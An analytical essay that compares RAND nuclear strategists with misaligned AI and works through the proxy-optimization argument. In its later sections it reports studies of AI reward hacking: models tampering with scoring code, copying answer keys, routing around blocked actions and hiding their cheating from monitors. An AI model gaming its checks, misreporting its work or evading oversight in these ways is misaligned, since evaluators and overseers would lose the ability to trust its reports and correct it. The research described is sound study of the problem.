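# Nuclear strategists as narrow optimizers, and how far the comparison with misaligned AI holds

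## The strategists, their critics and what would count as anticipating AI arguments

In the 1950s and 1960s a few hundred American civilians, most of them economists, mathematicians, engineers and political scientists, studied nuclear war for a living. They advised the United States Air Force, and later the Secretary of Defense, on which bombers and missiles to buy, where to keep them and what threats to make with them. Critics complained that these strategists had reduced the survival of whole populations to a calculation. They said the strategists picked a quantity they could measure, looked for the policy that maximized it, and lost sight of what people value. Researchers now make a similar-sounding complaint about artificial intelligence (AI). They warn that a capable system will pursue the objective its makers gave it, or one it picked up in training, at the expense of what its makers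 wanted. It is harder to tell whether the two complaints share an argument as well as a vocabulary, because that depends on what the strategists' critics were objecting to and how strictly one defines "anticipate".

### The RAND Corporation and its two methods

Many of the best-known strategists worked for the RAND Corporation, a research organization in Santa Monica, California, that began as a military project in 1945. Prasad and Schneider, in *When RAND Made Magic in Santa Monica*, trace it to a wartime success, when civilian scientists advising the Army Air Force proposed stripping the armour from B-29 bombers in the Pacific to make them lighter and faster. More of the bombers came home because the Japanese defences could not keep up with them, although doctrine had held that unprotected planes would be shot down. General Henry "Hap" Arnold wanted to keep such advisers after the war,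 and he and General Curtis LeMay, known for the bombing of Japan, found $10 million in unspent war funds to pay for them.

So the civilians' authority rested from the start on a calculation that had proved better than the officers' judgment. In the Pacific, everyone agreed that the goal was to get the bombers back. The quarrels came later, over questions where the goal itself was in doubt.

The Air Force remained RAND's main client, supplying 95 percent of its outside funding at the beginning and still 68 percent in 1959. RAND sometimes contradicted it. When the Air Force commissioned a study to show that the Navy's Polaris missiles were inferior to its own bombers, RAND found the missiles superior. The most famous case is a 1954 study, led by Albert Wohlstetter, on where the Strategic Air Command should base its long-range nuclear bombers. The command then had 32 bases across Europe and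 Asia. Wohlstetter's team found that low-flying Soviet aircraft could evade radar and destroy the bombers on the ground, eliminating any threat of retaliation. The team recommended keeping the force in the United States and dispersing it. LeMay, by then the head of the command, resisted because he worried about losing some of his control over the bombers. Wohlstetter bypassed him and went to the Secretary of Defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who accepted the recommendations.

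This episode fits poorly with the picture of RAND as a narrow optimizer. The bombers were meant to deter an attack by being able to survive one, and according to Prasad and Schneider, the analysts kept that purpose in mind while the general defended his command.

The base study used *systems analysis*, RAND's method of comparing whole weapon systems or strategies by their calculated costs and effects. The analyst assumes one decision-maker with one aim, lists the options, works out what each would cost and achieve, and ranks them. Its use spread well beyond bombers. Robert McNamara, who became Secretary of Defense in 1961, brought with him a group of RAND scholars known as the Whiz Kids. They introduced a budgeting system based on modelling the most cost-effective way to reach a desired outcome, and in 1965 President Johnson required nearly every executive agency to adopt it.

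*Game theory* is the study of what two or more parties, each with its own preferences, should do when the result depends on what the others do. John von Neumann, who wrote the founding book of the subject with the economist Oskar Morgenstern, had a RAND contract that paid him $200 a month for the thoughts he had while shaving. The economist Thomas Schelling used the theory to study threats and surprise attack. *Strategy as Intellectual History* (Isaac, 2018) retells his best-known example. A homeowner hears a noise at night, takes a gun downstairs and meets an armed burglar. Both would much prefer that the burglar leave and nobody shoot. But the burglar may suspect that the homeowner is about to fire, and a surprise shot would be so catastrophic that this suspicion gives him a reason to fire first. The homeowner can work this out, which gives her a reason to fire before he does. He can work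 that out too, and the reasoning continues without end, so each has good reason to start a gunfight that neither wants.

Both of these people have reasonable preferences, and the trap comes from how those preferences interact. The homeowner wants to live and to avoid killing anyone, and a fuller or kinder statement of her aims would not get her out of it. So a critic who blames nuclear strategy for spirals like this is making a different complaint from one who says the strategists maximized the wrong quantity.

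### Objectives, utilities and proxies

Some terms from decision theory help to distinguish these complaints. Suppose a town council wants emergency callers to survive, can afford one ambulance, and hires an analyst to decide where to garage it. The council is the *principal*, the body on whose behalf the analyst acts. (The council could itself be called an agent of the townspeople, just as the strategists worked for an air force that worked for a government.) An *objective* is whatever a person, institution or machine is set to achieve, whether or not it matches what the principal wants.

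*Utility* is a number attached to an outcome so that better outcomes get higher numbers. Here a caller who survives counts as 1 and a caller who dies as 0. Since nobody knows in advance how a given call will end, the analyst weights each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. That sum is the *expected utility* of an option:

EU(option) = Σ p(outcome | option) × u(outcome)

Survival chances are hard to observe, so the analyst may use something easier to measure, such as average response time. That is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for something valued. Nine calls in ten might come from the town centre and be mostly minor, while the tenth is a crash on the highway.

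| | Garage in the centre | Garage by the highway |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes to a call in the centre | 4 | 10 |
| Minutes to a highway crash | 20 | 5 |
| Average response time, in minutes | 5.6 | 9.5 |
| Chance that a caller in the centre survives | 99% | 99% |
| Chance that a crash victim survives | 30% | 80% |
| Expected utility | 0.921 | 0.971 |

The garage in the centre scores much better on the proxy, but it is the worse choice by the council's own standards, because about five more people would die in every hundred calls. The analyst's arithmetic is correct, but the proxy gives a minute saved on a sprained ankle the same weight as a minute saved on a severed artery, while the council values the second more.

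Utility in the formula can include anything the principal cares about, such as fairness between districts, dread, or the wish not to be a murderer. Expected utility is therefore not a narrow standard in itself, and a critic who calls its users narrow has to say where the narrowness comes in. The formula also takes utility (u) and probability (p) as separate inputs, so an agent with excellent values but false beliefs has the right u and the wrong p, and will do harm too. The assumptions behind the formula are open to dispute, as Isaac notes. Daniel Ellsberg, himself a RAND analyst, was one critic of putting numerical probabilities on uncertain events.

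### Three accusations

The critics' general charge is that the strategists took a quantity they could calculate, such as targets destroyed per dollar or survivors after a nuclear exchange, and treated the policy that scored best on it as the best policy. They argue that the score left out or distorted the things people care about most, so more rigorous analysis only made the strategists more confident in the wrong policy.

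That sentence packs together at least three accusations, and the ambulance can separate them.

One is that the analyst measured the wrong thing. The council wants to save lives, but the analyst minimizes minutes, which doesn't necessarily save the most lives. The standard example from the strategists' own work is an early RAND study of how to bomb the Soviet Union, which sought the most damage for the least cost. The remedy is a better measure, which the analyst should readily ask for after seeing the table above.

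The analyst may also have left values out. Suppose he now counts survival correctly but ignores the council's promise that no district would go without cover. The remedy is less obvious here. He could add a term for the promise, if anyone can say how many lives it is worth, or he could give the council a partial answer and tell it to judge the rest.

The last accusation is that somebody holds bad values. For example, a council might care only about callers who pay local taxes. Even if it states this aim exactly and the analyst serves it without error, outsiders will still object. Better measurement won't help them, so they need to persuade the council or vote it out.

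Measuring the wrong thing is a *specification error*, a gap between the objective as stated and what its author wanted. Bad values lead to a *value dispute*, a disagreement about what anyone should want, which would remain even if each side stated its aims perfectly. Leaving values out can be either, which is why the accusations are easy to confuse. If the analyst forgot the promise to the outlying districts, he made a specification error. If he knew of it and thought it sentimental, he and the council have a value dispute. Showing the result to the person who set the objective and asking whether it is what they meant usually distinguishes the cases, since a no points to a specification error and a yes to a value dispute.

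An uproar over RAND in 1958 shows that people can object to strategists' values without disputing their measurements. A RAND study called *Strategic Surrender* examined the historical conditions under which states had surrendered. According to Prasad and Schneider, politicians were furious that RAND had explored when surrender might make strategic sense for the United States, and the Senate voted 88 to 2 to forbid federal funding for studies of American surrender. The senators objected to treating surrender as an option at all, not to how the study measured defeat. They thought the strategists too soft. The more familiar moral attack, such as the one the mathematician Anatol Rapoport made on the RAND physicist Herman Kahn and his colleagues, came from critics who thought them monstrous. It combined objections to what the calculations omitted with objections to what the strategists were prepared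 to accept.

The warning about AI mainly concerns specification error and related failures, in which a system pursues something other than what its designers want, with results the designers themselves would deplore. A critic in the 1960s who held that Kahn had the wrong values was therefore making a different argument, though the two may sound alike.

### What others have compared

Comparisons between the nuclear age and AI are easy to find. Most of them compare something other than objectives.

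Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, gives the fullest comparison of RAND analysts with people in AI. Drawing on Ellsberg's memoir, he describes analysts who worked seventy-hour weeks and believed they knew more about the danger than the President did. Two of them declined a generous pension plan because they did not expect to live to collect it, and Belfield reports hearing similar remarks about pensions from people who worry about AI. His point is that the analysts were wrong about the size of the Soviet missile force. In the late 1950s the Air Force and the CIA predicted that the Soviet Union would have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961. An intelligence estimate of June 1961 put the number at four, against about forty on the American side. Ellsberg later wrote that he and his colleagues had been working "obsessively, on a wrong problem", and had made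 the world less safe. Belfield fears that AI researchers could likewise talk a government into a crash programme against a rival who is not racing.

In terms of the formula, this is a failure of p. The analysts had a decent goal, preventing nuclear war, but they were wrong about the size of the Soviet arsenal, and a better objective would not have corrected their count. Readers also objected that two cases chosen because they ended in error cannot show that such errors are typical. Belfield agreed, and said he had meant them as a cautionary tale about one possible outcome.

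Other writers compare people by their roles. *Narratives as catalysts of catastrophic trajectories* likens the heads of the large AI companies, including Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, to Edward Teller, Lewis Strauss and Curtis LeMay, as champions of fast development. Teller was a physicist, Strauss a government official and LeMay a general. None was a systems analyst, so the comparison is about advocacy and has little to do with method. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) examines who decides how much risk is tolerable. It credits Cold War analysis of nuclear systems with fixing thresholds that society came to accept, and accuses AI companies and safety organizations of setting their own, skewed by talk of an arms race. This is a complaint that the wrong people are acting as the principal and choosing the objective, whatever the objective is.

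Other work compares AI with nuclear weapons as dangers or as technologies. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, Stanford University's centre for international security, warns that equating AI with a nuclear attack revives the all-or-nothing thinking that drove the arms race, and proposes nuclear winter as a better comparison. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) discuss why nuclear weapons are the favourite analogy of leading figures in AI, and how much eighty years of nuclear governance can teach about such a different technology. Neither is about strategists as a type of reasoner.

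Two works bring the AI systems themselves into the comparison. *Children of War* asks whether a Cold War mindset might turn AI systems into cold warriors that take on the hostility of the people who build them. It responds to a strategy paper, co-written by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, that recommends deterrence on the Cold War model. A system that took on its makers' hostility would be doing what they wanted, so this worry is closer to the accusation of bad values than to the accusation of a mismeasured goal.

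In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, all since superseded, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, the models chose from a ladder of thirty options, adapted from Kahn's, that ran from surrender to thermonuclear launch. Each model stated an intention publicly and then chose its action privately, so Payne could see when it bluffed. Over 329 turns the models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning. Payne compared their play with what Schelling, Kahn and the political scientist Robert Jervis had written about commitment, escalation and misperception, and found support for all three theorists. He also found that no model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even under acute pressure; at most, the models reduced the level of violence.

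These striking results are evidence about whether the machines act like the leaders in strategic theory, but much weaker evidence about why. Payne distinguishes between models that invoke the theories and models whose behaviour merely fits them. The models presumably also learned from text that often mentions Schelling and Kahn, so any resemblance may come from reproducing that text. Showing that strategist and machine go wrong *for the same reason* takes a different kind of evidence and a clearer idea of what a good analogy is.

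### When is an analogy more than a likeness?

The philosopher Mary Hesse developed the most useful account of analogical reasoning in the 1960s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains it with an argument from 1785, in which Thomas Reid reasoned that other planets might have inhabitants. A table of the argument would have one column for Earth and one for Mars. Both planets orbit the sun, have at least one moon, turn on an axis and are subject to gravity. Earth supports life, so perhaps Mars does too.

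Hesse called the matches across the columns horizontal relations, and the connections between a thing's properties within a column vertical relations. Reid's horizontal relations are sound, but his vertical ones are weak because he gave no reason to think that having a moon has much to do with having inhabitants. For an argument of this kind, Hesse required observable similarities and, in the source column, a causal relation between the shared properties and the property to be carried over. She added that the two cases must not be known to differ in something essential to that causal relation. For example, heat resembles a flowing fluid in many ways, and physicists made good use of the comparison. But fluid is conserved as it flows, and Hesse held that the analogy was no longer acceptable once physicists learned that heat is not conserved.

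A strategist and an AI system resemble each other in what they do. Each gets an objective from someone else, usually in measurable terms, and searches for an option that scores well. Each can return an answer that the principal, on reflection, hates. But the causes of those bad answers need examining. An air force might keep using a bad measure because it favours the air force's budget, or because no officer wants to be the one to question it. A trained model has no budget to defend. If the causes differ, a remedy that worked for one is weak evidence about what would work for the other.

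According to the encyclopedia, Hesse's conditions are too strict as a general theory. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, including its colour and its ability to melt metals. He predicted that lightning would also share a thirteenth, attraction to pointed rods. His argument was good even though he knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the thirteenth. This is a fair objection if the purpose of an analogy is to suggest something worth testing, and Franklin did end by calling for the experiment. But showing that two *arguments* are the same takes more than a promising resemblance, because an argument includes its reasons as well as its conclusion. Two people who predict that a bridge will fall, one because of rust and the other because of a curse, are making different arguments.

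Even a sound analogy gives a hypothesis only limited support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* describes a disagreement about how much. Hesse thought that an analogy based on observed similarities could make a hypothesis more probable, while the philosopher Paul Bartha thinks an analogy can only make it plausible enough to take seriously. On either view, showing that RAND analysts fell into a trap would not show that AI systems will.

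### When does an old text anticipate a new one?

Historians of ideas have their own worry about comparisons across time. In *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas*, Skinner (1969) attacked the habit of reading later doctrines into earlier books. His example is Marsilius of Padua, a fourteenth-century writer who made some remarks about the executive role of a ruler and the legislative role of the people. Scholars have debated whether Marsilius founded the doctrine that political freedom requires keeping these two powers separate. Skinner thought the question meaningless because Marsilius could not have meant to contribute to a debate whose terms did not yet exist. The doctrine grew out of a theory about how Rome lost its liberty, which writers first put forward some two centuries after Marsilius died. Marsilius took his remarks from Aristotle, and they do not concern political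 freedom.

Skinner especially scorned the word "anticipation", as in the claim that Locke's theory of signs anticipates Berkeley's metaphysics, since Locke can hardly have intended to do that. He was just as strict about influence. Similar passages are not enough to show that a later author borrowed from an earlier one. A historian should also show that the later author knew the earlier work, could not have found the idea elsewhere, and could not have come to it independently. Few claims of influence meet all three conditions, and the last may be nearly impossible to meet.

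Skinner held that there are no perennial problems, only particular questions with particular answers. Taken strictly, his position would rule out this inquiry. Knight (2012) defends the older practice of following an idea from one period to the next, and replies that the charge of ignoring context confuses ideas with words. This reply seems right but incomplete. A RAND economist who never used the word "reward" might still have described what happens when a reward diverges from the purpose it was meant to serve, and someone who did write about machines and goals might have meant something else by them.

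The charge of anachronism also applies less to the strategists' critics than it did to Marsilius. They wrote about sixty years before the present debate, and some of its terms were already in use. RAND built one of the world's first computers and did early work on the idea of a general artificial intelligence, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener was warning about machines that learn to play war games while the strategists were still at work. One can check whether a given author had machines in mind.

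Skinner's criticism doesn't rule out a modest sense of "anticipation", in which an earlier text anticipates a later one if it makes the same claim and gives the same reason for it. This doesn't imply that the earlier author foresaw the later argument. Whether the later author had read the earlier text is a separate question.

To count as anticipating arguments about misaligned AI, a text has to say that pursuing a stated objective can defeat what the person who set it wanted. A text that says the objective was wicked makes a different claim.

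To anticipate the AI argument, a text has to explain the harm by the same mechanism, which is Hesse's demand for matching vertical relations. In the AI argument, harm results when a capable agent searches hard for whatever scores best on an imperfect measure. Vanity, careerism, poor intelligence and mutual fear can also produce terrible policies, but they are different mechanisms.

Another test is whether there is a documented line of influence from the earlier text to later writers. Citations, letters, shared teachers or an author's own testimony would count as evidence, but resemblance would not. If a text passes the tests of claim and mechanism but fails this one, two people had the same idea independently. A text that fails on mechanism can still pass this test if later writers drew on it for something else.

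The legend of King Midas is a good test case because writers on AI retell it so often. A god grants Midas's wish that everything he touches turn to gold. His bread and wine turn to gold, he begins to starve, and he begs to be rid of the gift. The story loosely fits the claim, because Midas gets exactly what he asked for and finds that he did not want it. But even this fit is open to doubt, because many readers have taken the story as a lesson about greed, and on that reading the fault lies in Midas's values, not his wording.

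The Midas legend lacks the mechanism in the AI argument, where a flawed objective is dangerous partly because the system is skilled at finding high-scoring options. The golden touch does not search for anything. It turns whatever Midas touches to gold, with no options to rank and no score to raise, so it would be no more dangerous if it were cleverer. Greater intelligence might even have prevented the harm, since a cleverer god might have foreseen that Midas would be unable to eat.

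Modern authors' retellings show that they know the Midas story, but don't prove that anyone learned the argument from it. An author who had already worked out the problem from economics or control engineering would cite Midas in the same way, as an illustration that every reader would recognize.

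## The AI argument about proxies, premise by premise

The search for high-scoring options, which the Midas story lacks, is one part of a longer argument. Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The objective that people state for an AI system leaves out some of what they want.
2. The system pursues that objective as stated, whatever they meant by it.
3. Stronger optimization widens the gap between the score and what they want.
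4. The system finds means that nobody foresaw and so nobody prohibited.
5. People correct the objective too late to prevent serious harm.

People who reject the conclusion reject different premises. For example, someone can grant the first four and still expect only minor problems that engineers fix one by one. The evidence also varies by premise. The third has a mathematical proof under stated assumptions, while the fifth is mostly a forecast.

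### The stated objective is incomplete

People care about more things than they can list, and some of those things are hard to measure. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of software that ranks posts and videos. Its designers want advertising revenue, meaningful interaction between users, varied content and a healthy community. Revenue is easy to measure, interaction and variety take effort and money to measure, and community health is extremely hard to measure, so the designers settle for an objective that combines revenue and interaction. Contracts between people have similar gaps, because terms are costly to draft and hard to enforce.

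One objection is that this way of building AI is obsolete. Developers of language models seldom write the whole objective by hand. They collect human judgments about which of two answers is better, train a second model to predict those judgments, and reward the language model for answers that the second model rates highly. An objective learned this way can include preferences that nobody thought to write down.

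In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) answer that specifying a safe objective for a very capable system in a complex world would take an impractically large number of bits. Designers may convey their wishes through code, a written constitution or a set of comparisons, but in each case they send a finite number of bits, and the resulting objective can't hold more information about their wishes than those bits carry.

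This is a good reply about completeness, but incompleteness alone is not a great threat. Every employment contract leaves things out, and most employees fill the gaps with common sense. A critic of RAND who said only that a number can't capture everything was stating just the first premise, which RAND's own economists accepted.

### The system pursues the objective as stated

The second premise is that AI systems don't fill the gaps as a sensible employee would. In reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned a high reward. The designer's intentions affect this process only through the reward.

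The best-known early case dates from 2016, when researchers at OpenAI described an agent that had learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The boat sped in circles collecting power-ups instead of completing the race (Rogero, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, 2026). Researchers call this *specification gaming*, behaviour that satisfies the stated objective while defeating its purpose. When the objective is a training reward, they also call it *reward hacking*.

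The boat is weak evidence for the premise because, as METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) points out, the agent had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented or how people intended the game to go. If ignorance was the only cause of its behavior, a system that understood people would not behave this way.

METR, an organization that tests AI models, found otherwise with o3, an OpenAI model since superseded. It gave o3 tasks in programming and AI research. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor, and a scoring program compared the output with a correct answer. o3 wrote code that found the correct answer that the scoring program had already computed, returned it, and disabled a mechanism that the timing depended on. METR then asked o3 ten times whether its plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered no each time.

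On HCAST, a broad suite of software tasks, METR found reward hacking in 0.7 percent of o3's runs. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it was more than 43 times as common, and on one of those tasks it eventually appeared in every run. METR suggests that RE-Bench may invite it by letting the model read the whole scoring function, though the tasks may also be harder. Staff picked out suspicious runs by their improbably high scores or with the help of a second model, then reviewed them by hand, so they may have missed some. People who attempted the same tasks could earn more money with a better score, yet METR knows of only one who cheated in a comparable way. (People did have simpler methods available, such as starting the clock late, and on rare occasions they used them.)

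Instructions against cheating made little difference. Rogero reproduces METR's figures for one task, run twenty times with each wording. o3 planned to cheat in 80 percent of runs with the original wording, 80 percent when asked not to cheat, and 70 percent when asked not to reward hack. When o3 was asked to use only methods the designer likely intended, the figure was 95 percent, but that is only three more runs than with the original wording.

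*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes a small, one-week replication in which o3 cheated in all ten runs, as judged by another model. Clearer instructions didn't help, but adding more detail about the situation cut the number of cheating runs to three. A system that pursued its score regardless would not respond to wording in this way.

The words "as stated" are also too strong. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that training almost never yields a model that exactly satisfies its objective, because the network may be unable to represent the ideal solution, the training data are finite, and training stops before it reaches the best available answer. METR adds that o3 received no reward for its scores in these tests, and takes the cheating as evidence of what the model learned in training.

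But none of this is a reason to expect a model's errors to lead it back to what the designer meant. These errors create a second gap, between the training reward and the goal the model's behaviour actually serves. A weaker form of the premise still holds: recent models sometimes do what scores well, even when they can state that the user didn't want it.

### Stronger optimization widens the gap

How much this matters depends on what happens as a system gets better at raising its score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the world as a list of L attributes, such as revenue and community health, and assume that a person always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute uses resources that could have raised another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. A robot receives a fixed proxy that rewards only J of the attributes, where J is less than L, and it keeps improving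 its score as far as these limits allow.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so the world would not yet have settled. The robot would do this without any hostility towards the omitted attribute, because lowering it doesn't reduce the proxy score.

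For example, suppose a person values two things, a and b, which share a budget of 100. Their true value to her is √a + √b, so each brings diminishing returns, but the proxy counts only a.

| a (the proxy score) | b | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 12.65 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.14 |
| 90 | 10 | 12.65 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.00 |

From 10 to 50, the score and the true value rise together, so anyone who checked would conclude that the proxy works. Past 50, the true value falls. At 90 it is back to its level at 10, and the last step, from 99 to 100, alone lowers it by 0.95. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's figures for the ranking software follow the same pattern with four attributes. The best attainable total there is 20, and a system that maximizes only revenue and interaction ends at about 14.

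The loss in the table stops at 10 because b can't go below zero. The second theorem gives the conditions under which there is no such limit. Optimization will eventually push the person below any given level of utility, however low, if at least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor, and if going far enough in any direction leads to states that are either impossible or worse than that level. When the second condition holds, the reason is usually diminishing returns. If the true value were log a + log b, for instance, it would fall without limit as b approached zero.

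The weakest assumption is that the attributes always compete, since an attribute the proxy omits can sometimes help raise the proxy. A factory manager who cares only about output has some reason to let the workers sleep, because tired workers produce less. But this protects the omitted attribute only up to the point where more of it stops raising the score, and the manager has no reason to allow more rest than that.

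The theorem describes one way a proxy can fail. The general phenomenon is called Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people put pressure on them to control something. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later distinguished four mechanisms, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarize. The town council's ambulance can illustrate them.

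In the *regressional* variant, the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated. The garage with the best recorded response time was probably helped by luck, so it will be somewhat worse than its score suggests. *Embedded Agency* treats this variant as the easiest to correct for, since one can discount the score in advance.

In the *extremal* variant, the correlation holds over the ordinary range and breaks down beyond it. Among typical garages, shorter average times may go with more survivors, but the shortest average comes from neglecting the highway. The table above shows the same pattern. This variant is harder to anticipate because the breakdown doesn't appear in data from the ordinary range.

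The *causal* variant arises when the proxy is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. Wealthy towns might have both newer ambulances and better hospitals, but a new ambulance won't then save the patients of a bad hospital. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. Informative answers tend to be long, so a model trained to predict human ratings may learn to give longer answers higher scores. Selecting answers by those scores then yields longer answers that are no better.

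In the *adversarial* variant, someone manipulates the proxy, as when an ambulance crew logs its arrivals early. The 2022 paper set this variant aside because its models were not capable enough to do this, but warned that later models might be. In 2025, in one of METR's tests, o3 replaced the operation that checks whether two values are equal, so that the scoring program marked every answer correct.

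How severe the failure gets depends on the kind of error in the proxy. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats the measure M as the goal G plus an error ξ:

M = G + ξ

If the errors follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the effect is very weak, because huge errors are so rare that a high score still mostly reflects a good result. But if the errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, huge errors dominate the top of the ranking, and among the highest scores, higher scores go with worse results. Timing exploits such as o3's plausibly belong to this second kind. Honest work might make a program several times faster, while disabling the clock makes it look almost infinitely fast, so a search for the fastest program will select one that disables the clock. Maier and colleagues think the severe case is the likely default for general-purpose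 AI, though they say nobody has characterized the errors mathematically.

The simplest version of the premise is that more capable models cheat more, and the experimental evidence for it is mixed. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) consists of programming problems whose tests a model can pass only by cheating. GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, cheated 54 percent of the time on one set of problems. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. *EvilGenie* (2025) also found that Anthropic's newer reasoning models cheated less than earlier ones on a fixed set of problems, but cautioned that the cheating might now occur on harder tasks instead. It found far more cheating on ambiguously worded problems.

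*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) offers some support for that caution. Thaman gave thirteen models, all now superseded, multi-step tasks that they could solve honestly or by taking shortcuts. In one task, which was to search a large log for certain identifiers, o3 found a file that the scoring program used and copied the answers from it. Cheating rates ranged from zero for two Claude models to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. On harder versions with the same shortcuts, every model's rate rose, and the two Claude models went from zero to 1.8 and 1.2 percent. Those two increases are too small to be reliable individually, but the pattern across all thirteen models is clear. Thaman concludes that models cheat when cheating is simpler than the honest solution. The type of training also mattered. DeepSeek-V3 has the same underlying model as R1-Zero but was trained mainly on examples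 rather than by reinforcement learning, and it cheated only 0.6 percent of the time.

The best evidence against the simple version is *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), which gave coding agents thirty programming tasks, the largest being an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not other tests that combined the same features. The researchers measured reward hacking as the gap between the pass rates on the visible and hidden tests. Every model could score almost perfectly on the visible tests, but stronger models did better on the hidden ones, so their gaps were smaller. The gap is an imperfect measure of reward hacking, because a poor programmer would show the same gap without gaming the tests. Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare, and that most failures were programs whose features worked separately but broke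 in combination.

Capability also differs from optimization pressure. A more capable model is better at honest work as well as at cheating, so it may need to cheat less. The premise is about searching harder for a high score on the same proxy, and here *SpecBench* supports it. Many agents worked inside a program that generated successive candidates and kept the one with the best visible score. More search didn't reliably close the gap, and in some settings widened it. In one run, the task was to write a compiler, which translates source code into instructions a computer can execute. An earlier candidate was a genuine compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The program instead kept a table of the correct outputs for the visible test programs, which passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

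### The system finds means that nobody foresaw

Marklund and colleagues explain why an objective that rewards outcomes can lead to surprises like that table. Such an objective is attractive because it can reward a system for curing cancer even when the designer doesn't know how to do it. But a designer who doesn't know the method can't vet it in advance. Rewarding a system for copying what people do avoids this problem, but the system then won't find new methods.

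Some of the results are ingenious. According to Rogero, Anthropic found in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which web-browsing test it was taking, then tried to find the answer key online and decode it. Anthropic documented two successes and sixteen failures.

Most exploits are more mundane, and ordinary precautions stop many of them. More than half of those in Thaman's study involved skipping or faking a required step, or reading answers left near the task. Thaman then restricted the models' access to files, protected the scoring code and checked the intermediate steps. Across all models, the rate of cheating fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while the share of tasks completed barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 percent. Thaman describes these precautions as straightforward but rare in public benchmarks. A careful engineer could therefore have foreseen and prevented many supposedly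 unforeseeable exploits.

The reply is that precautions work against exploits people already know about. Thaman expects diminishing returns from precautions as models find subtler exploits. Rogero reports that when the developers of Qwen, a family of Chinese models, blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, the agents tried to get around the block with other commands. So this premise holds less often than the popular examples suggest, but it will probably hold more often as models improve.

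### Correction comes too late

A flawed objective does little harm if people correct it promptly, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a version of this. Their theorems about loss assume a proxy that never changes. If the person instead revises it at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes that matter most to her then, she can guarantee improvement. In the two-attribute example, she would stop the robot at 50. The guarantee requires that the robot not waste resources, not change the world faster than she can react, and not obstruct her revisions. The fifth premise is in effect a prediction that the second or third condition will fail.

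In the example, the score climbs steadily through 50, so someone who can't observe b can't tell that the true value has begun to fall. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance for real systems either, and that developers should therefore accept a limit on how far they optimize general-purpose AI. Marklund and colleagues find that, in their model, holding capability at the right level averts catastrophe and gives valuable outcomes. But they assume that a highly capable system with an arbitrary goal would leave the world much worse off than a system that acts at random. A sceptic would question that assumption first, since it builds in much of the danger.

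The evidence so far favours the optimists. Marklund and colleagues themselves write that most known reward hacking is benign and that designers can typically fix it by changing the objective. METR also called o3's cheating relatively benign, because o3 described it openly and the resulting programs usually failed in obvious ways.

That comfort depends on the cheating staying visible. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking exercises. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* explains that each model had to find a hidden string of text inside a simulated environment while keeping to set rules. AISI counted any step outside the rules or the scope of the task as cheating. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports cheating rates of 14.1 percent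 for GPT-5.4, 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4 percent for GPT-5.5 and 9.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7, over 475 runs per model. Unlike o3, these models did not reliably admit the cheating when asked, and their written reasoning often did not mention it.

Cheating also makes it harder to know how capable a model is. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR measures ability as a time horizon, which is the time skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust.

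METR still found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was so overt, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. (OpenAI had to approve the text before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.) METR added that if future models visibly misbehaved much less, that could be a reason for more concern, because they might have learned to evade detection. It had described in 2025 how a developer could cause this by penalizing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, which also teaches the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. The worry is reasonable, but it makes the premise hard to refute from outside, since both frequent cheating and its disappearance can count as evidence for the premise. METR says that settling the matter would take deep access to a developer's internal systems.

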